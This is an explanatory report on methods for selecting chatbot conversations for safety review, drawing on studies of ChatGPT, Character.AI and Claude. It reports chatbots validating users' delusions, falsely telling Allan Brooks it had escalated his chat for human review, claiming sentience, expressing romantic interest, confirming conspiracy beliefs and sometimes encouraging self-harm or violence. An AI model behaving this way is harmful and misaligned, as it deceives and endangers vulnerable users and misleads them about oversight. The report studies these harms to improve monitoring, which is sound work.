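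The purpose of chatbot use seems to matter at least as much as its frequency. In the US, Perlis and colleagues found a link between depression and personal use, but not use for work or school. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, asked 3,283 Chinese university students how often they used AI for study or work, and found no link with depressive symptoms. This fits the US result fairly well, since the question left out most personal use.

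Studies of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, suggest sampling transcripts by both how much people use a chatbot and what they use it for. *The Rise of AI Companions (2025)* found that using chatbots for companionship was more strongly linked to lower well-being among intensive users. The researchers surveyed 1,131 people, according to Stanford (2026).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed 439 Character.AI users for about a year. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, but early intensity had no significant direct link with later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. Sustained heavy use was associated with lower well-being. A company that selects transcripts by usage volume should therefore probably look at months of use, whereas one day of heavy use was enough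 to put a user on OpenAI's list.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people somewhat less lonely, and they met more people in person. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. Safety reviewers could hardly detect this sort of harm, because the transcripts would mostly show ordinary work.

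### How much harm a company misses by reading only heavy users

Suppose that in the earlier example, with 1,000 harmful conversations out of a million, heavy users hold 10% of all conversations, and theirs are harmful twice as often as everyone else's. Heavy users would then account for (10 × 2) / (10 × 2 + 90), or about 18%, of the harmful conversations, which is roughly 180 of the 1,000. Even with more reviewers, a company that reads only heavy users' conversations would miss the other 82%.

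The table shows how this changes with the harm rate. The last column assumes that reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the heavy users.

| Heavy users' harm rate compared with others' | Share of harmful conversations they hold | Share the company misses | Harmful conversations found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 18% | 82% | 1.8 |
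| 5 times | 36% | 64% | 3.6 |
| 9 times | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 20 times | 69% | 31% | 6.9 |

Heavy users would account for half of the harmful conversations only if their harm rate were nine times the usual rate. Even if they accounted for all of them, reviewing 1,000 of their conversations at random would find only ten harmful ones, compared with the 38 that reviewers found using the hypothetical classifier.

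Usage volume works better as a second filter. With the doubled harm rate, the original classifier would flag about 2,140 of the heavy users' conversations, including 145 harmful ones. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these would find about 68 harmful conversations. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for everyone, which is doubtful because longer chats give it more chances to raise a false alarm. Reviewers would also miss the 655 harmful conversations that the classifier flagged among other users.

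### Drawing conversations or drawing users

A company can over-represent heavy users without meaning to. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are heavy users with 100 conversations each and the rest have about nine each. If the company draws 1,000 conversations at random, about 100 will come from heavy users, although they make up only 1% of users. Each conversation is equally likely to be drawn, so someone with 100 conversations has 100 chances to appear. If the company draws 1,000 users at random instead, only about ten will be heavy users.

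Sampling conversations suits questions about the chatbot, such as whether a model update has made harmful replies more common, but it can't show how many people are affected. The 1,000 harmful conversations could come from 1,000 people or from 50 people with 20 each, and the estimated prevalence would be 0.1% either way. To distinguish these cases, the company has to sample users. The choice of unit can change the estimate a great deal. In OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment, the share of users was five times the share of messages.

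If a company samples users, it must decide how much of each person's history to read. Reading one random conversation per person limits the work and the intrusion, but it would usually miss a heavy user with one dangerous conversation in 100, so it would understate how many people are in trouble. Reading everything would fix that, but reviewers would have to read about 10,000 transcripts instead of 1,000, and they would see the full histories of people chosen purely by chance. A company could have a classifier score the full histories and show reviewers only each person's highest-scoring conversation, but it would then depend on the classifier again.

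If the company has read one conversation per user and wants to estimate the share of all conversations that are harmful, it can weight each conversation by how many its user had. A heavy user's conversation then counts as 100 and a typical user's as about nine. This weighting makes the estimate more variable, because one harmful conversation from a heavy user can change it a lot.

The choice between these draws makes little difference to how much harm reviewers find. In the example, 1,000 random conversations would include an average of 1 harmful conversation, and taking one conversation from each of 1,000 random users would yield about 0.92.

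## Conversation length: chats of users who reported delusions

A company can rank individual conversations by length, rather than users by how much they chat, just by counting messages. One reason to read the longest conversations is that the chatbot may behave worse in them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then breaking its own rules many messages later. Another reason is that some harms take a long time to develop. The best-documented examples are users who became delusional over weeks of chatting, holding on to false beliefs despite clear evidence against them.

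### The Allan Brooks conversation

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, started by asking ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). The conversation grew to more than a million words over 300 hours. Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He believed this for about three weeks, until Google's Gemini chatbot helped him see that it was false. If the 300 hours all fell within those weeks, he averaged about 14 hours of chatting a day.

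Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed the whole transcript using classifiers that OpenAI had published with its research on emotional use. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Axios reported over 80% for these two measures and a third, excessive validation.

The flags are too dense to be a few stray errors. But Adler tested only one transcript, and without the same scores for ordinary long chats, nobody can tell how unusual Brooks's scores were. An overly agreeable model might score nearly as high in a chat with a user who is planning a garden.

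Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chat. By Adler's account, the replies were largely generic or misdirected. Support staff offered advice about personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the safety team.

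ChatGPT made this worse by falsely telling Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review "as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or access the system that flags conversations, as Futurism reported, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it lacked this ability.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and introduced break reminders during long sessions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported after the October 2025 update that the model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, harder conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing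 tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

OpenAI's May 2026 update helps ChatGPT connect warning signs within and across chats. It covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others but not delusions, so it would not cover a user like Brooks, who was convinced of a false discovery but threatened nobody. OpenAI also has not said that it uses conversation length to choose chats for human review.

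### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Among messages with an identifiable model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming to be sentient. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, each message along with the three messages before it as context, and had it score the message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. The threshold for a match was seven for most codes and nine for codes about suicide and violence, where the researchers wanted fewer false alarms.

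To check the results, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked and ten at random, for a total of 560. Three people judged each message. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.613 among the human judges and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of messages.

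The model was much less accurate on some codes than on others. The rates below are averages across the 19 users, with each user weighted equally regardless of how much they used the chatbot.

| What the message showed | Share of that side's messages | Model's marks that human judges confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
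| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the rate for sentience claims is fairly sound and the rate for grand significance could be far too high.

Because messages about suicide and violence are sensitive, two researchers reread every one the model had marked. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 marked for thoughts of violence towards others. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often the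 chatbot encouraged violence, giving a third of cases in one place and 17% in another.

### Romance, sentience and longer chats

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of messages appear in longer conversations. For each code, they predicted the number of messages still to come, taking into account how far into the conversation the message was. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

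The analysis mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, because a longer conversation has more messages left at any given fraction of the way through. Romance might prolong a chat, or people who are already deeply involved might become romantic, and the analysis doesn't establish which. In either case, length would be a useful hint for a reviewer, though a weak one because the researchers compared conversations only within this group of harmed users.

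In their counts, the median conversation had only 14 messages, but 18 of the 19 users had at least one with more than 400, and the longest had 5,067. The remaining user had supplied a single conversation of 125 messages. Of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history. A company looking for very long chats could therefore have noticed most of these users before they had held half of their conversations.

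However, users can easily evade a length rule by accident. One participant pasted the same text into many conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality, and each new conversation restarted the message count. Adler advises that chatbots nudge people to start new chats, which may well protect users but would also restart the count. Counting messages by account avoids this problem but brings back the difficulties of scoring whole accounts.

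### Why the logs can't show how risky long chats are

Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The logs can therefore show how common long chats are among harmed users. A company choosing what to review needs to know how common harm is among people with long chats, which these logs can't show.

Even if nearly all users who are developing delusions have long conversations, they can be a small share of all users who do. Suppose that 700 of a million users are developing delusions, based on OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 95% of them, or 665 people, have a conversation of more than 400 messages. If 1% of all other users also have such a conversation, about 6% of the people selected by length are developing delusions. If 10% of other users do, the share is below 1%. The 19 logs are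 equally consistent with both cases.

Finding the true share would require a random sample of long chats from all users, including novelists, programmers and people practising a language. Only the companies have those chats. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised data with outside researchers, including data on borderline cases that did not lead to reported harm.

### How length inflates flags

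Long chats also get more false alarms, as do accounts with many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, each harmless message has a 1 − *f* chance of not being flagged. If the errors are also independent, a harmless conversation of *n* messages has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of getting at least one flag and entering the queue.

| Messages in the conversation | Chance of a false alarm if *f* = 0.1% | Chance of a false alarm if *f* = 0.01% |
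|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,067 | 99% | 40% |

Suppose a company has a million harmless conversations, of which 990,000 have ten messages and 10,000 have 1,000 messages. If *f*, the chance of wrongly flagging any one message, is 0.1%, the company would wrongly flag about 9,900 of the short conversations and 6,300 of the long ones. Long conversations would be 1% of the traffic but 39% of the false alarms, and would take up nearly all of the reading time.

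Real classifiers can be much worse than this. The model that Moore and colleagues used wrongly marked 11.8% of randomly chosen messages that human judges considered negative. A 14-message conversation has about seven messages from each side, so even one typical code would produce at least one false mark in about 58% of such conversations. The rate might be lower in ordinary chats, which contain fewer borderline messages. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people read the messages.

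### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to require more flags in longer chats. A harmless conversation of 1,000 messages gets one false flag on average when *f* is 0.1%. If the company sends it to a reviewer only after five flags, the chance of a false alarm falls from 63% to about 0.4%. However, this rule misses some harmful chats. If 50 of the 1,000 messages are harmful and the classifier catches each with a probability of 10%, a single-flag rule would select the chat almost every time, but the five-flag rule would select it only about 72% of the time.

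Selecting chats by their share of flagged messages would easily have picked out Brooks's transcript but, as with accounts, this method can miss one dangerous message among many harmless ones. For harms that a single message can reveal, a company could keep the single-flag rule and raise the score needed for a flag. *f*, the chance of falsely flagging a single message, would have to fall to about one in 100,000 to keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for a 1,000-message conversation. With the higher threshold, the classifier would probably miss more of the vaguely worded messages.

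As with accounts, errors within one chat are rarely independent. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in 99 of every 100 harmless chats but wrongly flags 10% of messages in the other one, perhaps a long horror story. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of a false alarm in a chat of 1,000 messages is about 1%, compared with the 63% that the formula gives. At that length, the horror story would get about 100 flags, so requiring five flags would not keep it out of the queue.

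*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes using a language model to evaluate each new message together with the entire conversation before it, and repeating the evaluation several times. The added context could help the model recognise fiction. Repetition should even out random errors, but not an error the model makes every time. The method also takes a lot of computation for long chats, because the model processes the whole conversation again at each new message. For 1,000 messages, one pass involves about 500,000 message readings, compared with about 4,000 if the model is given only each message and the three before it.

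### Counting harmful chats per hour of reading

Yield per transcript overstates the value of reviewing long chats because it ignores reading time. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words. In that time, the reviewer could read 800 transcripts at five minutes each, and about 31 would be harmful at the 3.85% precision of the classifier in the earlier example. A full-time reviewer reads 600,000 words a week at that speed, so one person could keep up with fewer than two users like Brooks.

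The next table compares three ways of using a reviewer's time under these assumptions: 4% of flagged short chats are harmful, 20% of flagged long chats (50,000 words each) are harmful, and a ten-minute excerpt reveals the harm in half of the harmful long chats.

| What the reviewer reads | Minutes per chat | Harmful chats found per 100 chats | Harmful chats found per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
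| Short chats in full | 5 | 4 | 48 |
| Long chats in full | 200 | 20 | 6 |
| Excerpts from long chats | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Reading long chats in full finds the most harm per transcript but by far the least per hour. Long chats take 40 times as long to read as short ones, so they would have to be harmful 40 times as often to yield as many harmful chats per hour. Excerpts do best per hour in this example, even though they reveal the harm in only half of harmful chats. That 50% is invented, and if excerpts revealed the harm in only a third of cases, they would find 40 harmful chats per 100 hours, fewer than short chats would.

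Harmful chats differ in importance, but yield per hour counts them all equally. A three-week delusion may justify many more hours of review than a brief rule violation. It also gives a company more time to step in, if someone notices early enough.

### What excerpts miss

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, recommends saving time by reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. It also recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths, since patterns may vary with length, and reading some in full.

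Reading only the start and end of Brooks's chat would have worked badly. It started with a harmless question about pi. The end would probably have alerted a reviewer, since by then he had realised that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, but it would have been too late to prevent them. A passage from the middle might have been enough. According to an article excerpted by Longreads, Gemini succeeded because it received the whole fantastical story in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. A human reviewer who opens a chat halfway through has a similar advantage.

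Random excerpts are good for finding behaviour that runs through a whole chat. If 85% of the chatbot's messages show unwavering agreement, almost any excerpt will show it. But random excerpts are very poor for finding rare messages. Moore and colleagues confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of 391,562 messages, so a random run of 11 messages from these logs would include one of those 69 at most 0.2% of the time, even though all the users had reported serious harm.

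Letting a classifier choose the excerpt makes more sense for rare messages. The researchers did roughly this to confirm the messages about suicide and violence, and had to reread only 214 marked messages. But this check could not find messages that the model had missed, and the high threshold made misses more likely. People can also use euphemisms for suicide that software doesn't recognise.

Even a well-chosen excerpt can make a belief look like fiction. One participant began by writing stories with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. Five turns from late in that conversation could look like more of the story, and a reviewer would need the earlier messages to see that the user had stopped pretending. A reviewer could also mistake fiction for reality after seeing a violent scene but not the request for a screenplay 200 messages earlier.

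A company could measure these errors by giving one reviewer excerpts from long chats and another the full text of the same chats, then comparing their decisions. Reading 50 chats of 50,000 words each in full would take about 167 hours. The sample would have to include some chats that no classifier had flagged.

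## User reports and ratings: evidence from Claude

Users can also help choose chats for review by reporting them or rating them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who reports their own chat presumably wants someone to read it, so reporting intrudes less on privacy than most other methods. But it depends on users noticing a problem, and they often don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that among the chats with Anthropic's Claude that users rated, those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

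### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think.

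A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the chat created an opening for one of these distortions. They rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | What creates it | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot may mislead the user about facts | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
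| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot | The user does this systematically |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | The user does this for many decisions in different areas of life |

A conversation can have the potential for disempowerment without causing harm. Doctors, for example, have a great deal of influence over what patients believe and do, and usually use it well. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting that they had followed Claude's advice or acting on a false belief.

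They also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. None of these is a harm in itself, but chats where they were more severe generally had more disempowerment potential.

### How the researchers sampled and rated 1.5 million chats

The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from Claude.ai's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded chats in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results don't cover people who were planning a crime. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.35%). The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising chats in bulk, to find what the chats had in common, and nobody read the raw text.

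Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer in their severe forms, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about one in 300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that went against the user's values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets an action may never return to the chat to say so.

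Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic.

The researchers checked Opus's ratings against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in total. Opus matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only when the person answered "severe".

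This check is too small to confirm such low rates. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in the full sample. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would number about 1,100. A model with that error rate would still make no such mistakes on 50 harmless conversations about 60% of the time.

In a test on 5,000 rated chats, the screening model also wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as high-precision estimates, and the 0.076% is best taken as a rough indication of scale. They estimate that, for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential.

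### Users often liked the worrying chats

The researchers then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than user-rated interactions overall. The pattern was consistent across subjects.

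Thumbs-down chats therefore contain a smaller proportion of these conversations than rated chats as a whole. Suppose users rate 100,000 chats, of which 5,000 have serious disempowerment potential. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of those 5,000 and to 70% of the rest. That leaves 29,500 thumbs-down chats, including 1,000 of the 5,000. A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of the thumbs-down chats will find about 34 with serious potential, compared with about 50 in a random 1,000 from all rated chats. A team that read all 29,500 would still miss the other 4,000.

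The chat summaries suggest that users were pleased, and had little reason to complain, because Claude agreed with what they already believed. It distorted reality mostly in this way, and only rarely by making things up. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and ordinary events at work as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

Users who had apparently adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most of those who acted on such a belief still held it at the end of the chat. Ratings were substantially lower when users had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Ratings were also lower for distorted value judgments, but that result is less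 certain because the researchers could not find a real example to test their classifier on.

The ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled. The analysis applied each rating to the whole conversation, but a user may have liked one useful answer in a long and otherwise worrying exchange. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

For a safety team, though, the practical problem is the same whatever the user's reason. The team could address it by sending reviewers some chats that have both a high classifier score and a thumbs-up. A complaints queue leaves these chats out, and reading them would also show how often the classifier flags chats that users were right to rate well.

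Ratings can also affect how a chatbot behaves, because companies use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how desirable they are, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. This result is less alarming than the raw ratings, but it means this kind of training can't be relied on to remove disempowering replies.

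### Why ratings can't show prevalence

Users choose which chats to rate, and rated chats seem to include a much higher share of personal or sensitive conversations than ordinary traffic does. The screening model kept 21.6% of the 5,000 rated chats in the test, compared with 7.35% of ordinary traffic. Worrying chats could therefore be more common among thumbs-down chats than in a random sample of all traffic, even though they are less common there than among rated chats overall.

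Inverse-probability weighting would correct for this if the company knew how likely users were to rate each kind of chat. Suppose 0.1% of all chats are harmful, and users rate 3% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. About 0.3% of rated chats will be harmful. The company would see the same 0.3% if harm were three times as common and users rated every kind of chat equally often. It can't tell from the ratings alone which case is true, because it doesn't know how many harmful chats went unrated. To find out, it would have to draw a random sample from all traffic, as Sharma and colleagues did for their main estimates.

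Trends in the ratings have the same weakness. The researchers used feedback data because Anthropic keeps it longer than ordinary chats. Moderate and severe potential became more common in this data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

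Better models could also produce such a rise without any more harm. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rated chats are worrying, or 5%. If the next model writes better code and 4,000 ratings from annoyed programmers disappear, the same 500 chats become 8.3% of the total. But a shift in subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

### Harms that users and outsiders notice

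Reports work best when the user recognises the harm, as did the people who regretted sending messages Claude had written. They can also reveal a bad reply that no classifier was built to detect. But a report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Allan Brooks wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, and his messages did not reach its safety team.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to send 20 reports of harmful content from ChatGPT. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered one within two weeks. The answer came after seven days and didn't identify which report it was about. The test used only one account, and OpenAI may have read reports it didn't answer. Still, a teenager who gets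 no reply probably won't report the next problem.

OpenAI's procedures also seem to suit reports about users better than reports about ChatGPT itself. The enforcement actions it lists include restricting accounts, stopping users from sharing content and removing forum posts. None of these would help a user who reports that ChatGPT encouraged them to starve themselves. That report needs to go to the staff who train and test the model.

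Other people can notice harms that the user can't. A wife may see that her husband has stopped sleeping and talks constantly about a secret discovery, while he gives every chat a thumbs-up. OpenAI accepts reports from users and outside sources, and has a web form for them. But relatives usually can't see the conversation or link to it. The company would have to find the account and decide whether to open someone's private chats at another person's request, and a jealous ex-partner could make the same request.

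OpenAI's linked parent accounts and Trusted Contact could make some of these reports easier to trust. The company could use them to prioritise concerns from a linked parent or the user's chosen contact, as well as to warn families. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online safety programme, noted that families had responded well to linked accounts but that OpenAI wanted to reach more parents.

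Some harms will produce almost no reports in time. A user planning a fraud or an attack won't report the chat that helps with it, and the victims don't know the chat exists.

### What companies publish about reports in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on the reports of illegal content they receive, which it calls notices. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the figures OpenAI publishes in a separate spreadsheet. The figures cover several services in the EU, including ChatGPT, its search function and the Sora video generator. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the relevant part of the Act in 2025.

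OpenAI sorts notices by the violation the sender alleged. If reviewers find a different violation, they act on that one, and if they find none, they close the report. The number of self-harm notices therefore measures how often senders chose that category, not how often reviewers confirmed it. Dividing enforcement actions by notices would not give the precision of user reports, because OpenAI can take several actions over one piece of content and counts each separately.

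The handling times need similar care. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and publishes the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 reports with a median of 100 hours, and two others have ten reports each, with medians of two and four hours. The published figure would be four hours, although nearly all the reports were in the subcategory with the 100-hour median. A published time of "0 hours" means a median between one and 30 minutes.

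Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Anthropic also publishes its figures in separate templates, and says their format doesn't always suit a service like Claude. The templates follow rules written for all kinds of online services, including those where strangers can see and report what a user posts. In a private chat, usually only the user can see what the chatbot wrote. It may also be legal for a chatbot to agree with a delusion, so the harms that Sharma and colleagues studied could be nearly absent from notices of illegal content.

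Outsiders may soon learn more about ChatGPT. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

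From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the risk assessment could extend to the chat function, but it is not yet clear whether it must. In the six months to October 2025, Claude averaged far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users needed for designation, according to Anthropic.

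### Appeals as reports of wrongful bans

A user who appeals a ban is also reporting that the company has made a mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals and 0.37% of the bans.

Neither percentage is the error rate of all bans. The 10.6% would be correct only if wrongly banned users were as likely to appeal as other banned users. They may be more likely to, since they have a better case and more reason to want their account back, while someone who opens accounts in bulk to send spam can open another. If so, the true error rate is below 10.6%. The 0.37% would be correct only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, but many people probably give up or never learn that they can appeal.

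The next table shows how much the answer depends on this unknown. It assumes that Anthropic reversed only bans that were wrong.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appealed and won | Wrongly banned accounts | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | About 10.6% |

Anthropic's ban total also isn't a count of harmful chats, because it doesn't separate bans for dangerous conversations from bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. Some of the appeals may concern bans from before January.

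In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the appeals (Anthropic, 2026). In the following six months, it banned nearly eight times as many accounts and the reversal rate tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse a ban. A single faulty rule that banned thousands of innocent users could also explain the increase.

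Reading successful appeals is a good way to find such a rule, because each one is likely a false alarm. But appeals only cover mistakes that users know about. If a classifier wrongly flags a chat and a reviewer dismisses the flag, the user usually never finds out and has nothing to appeal. Appeals also don't reveal dangerous accounts that the company failed to ban.

To estimate the error rate, Anthropic could draw 1,000 bans at random, whether or not the users appealed, and have staff who were not involved in the original decisions review them. If ten were wrong, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which is far narrower than the range in the table. At five minutes per case, the review would take one person about two weeks.

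## Grouping chats before reading them: Anthropic's Clio

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, groups chats by topic and gives staff a short description of each group. Classifier scores, message counts and user reports, by contrast, pick out individual chats or accounts. Clio is useful to a safety team mainly because it may reveal kinds of misuse that nobody thought to build a classifier for.

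### How Clio sorts chats

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues drew some samples by picking conversations at random, which gives each one the same chance of being chosen. For others, they picked Claude's replies at random and kept one copy of each conversation containing those replies, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. A model can then narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chat relates to US politics.

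Next, a small model reads each conversation and records several "facets", such as its language, what the user wanted, and how concerning it is on a scale from 1 to 5. For open-ended facets, the model writes at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, locations and other identifying details.

Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into *k* groups, where *k* can be in the thousands. It places *k* centre points among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the exact values of *k* secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

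Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining group, along with the 50 closest summaries from outside it for contrast, and writes a name and description for the group. In a final privacy check, a model rates each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes any that score below 3. Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and move to narrower ones.

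Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read them all.

### How accurate the groups are

The researchers checked the summaries of 200 conversations by hand, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety software. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which is preferable for safety work. The researchers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there.

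The researchers then tested the whole process on 19,476 invented chats about 20 known topics. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute part of the drop to overlap between topics and to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented chats less realistic. Confusing two harmful topics may not matter much if a reviewer looks at both groups.

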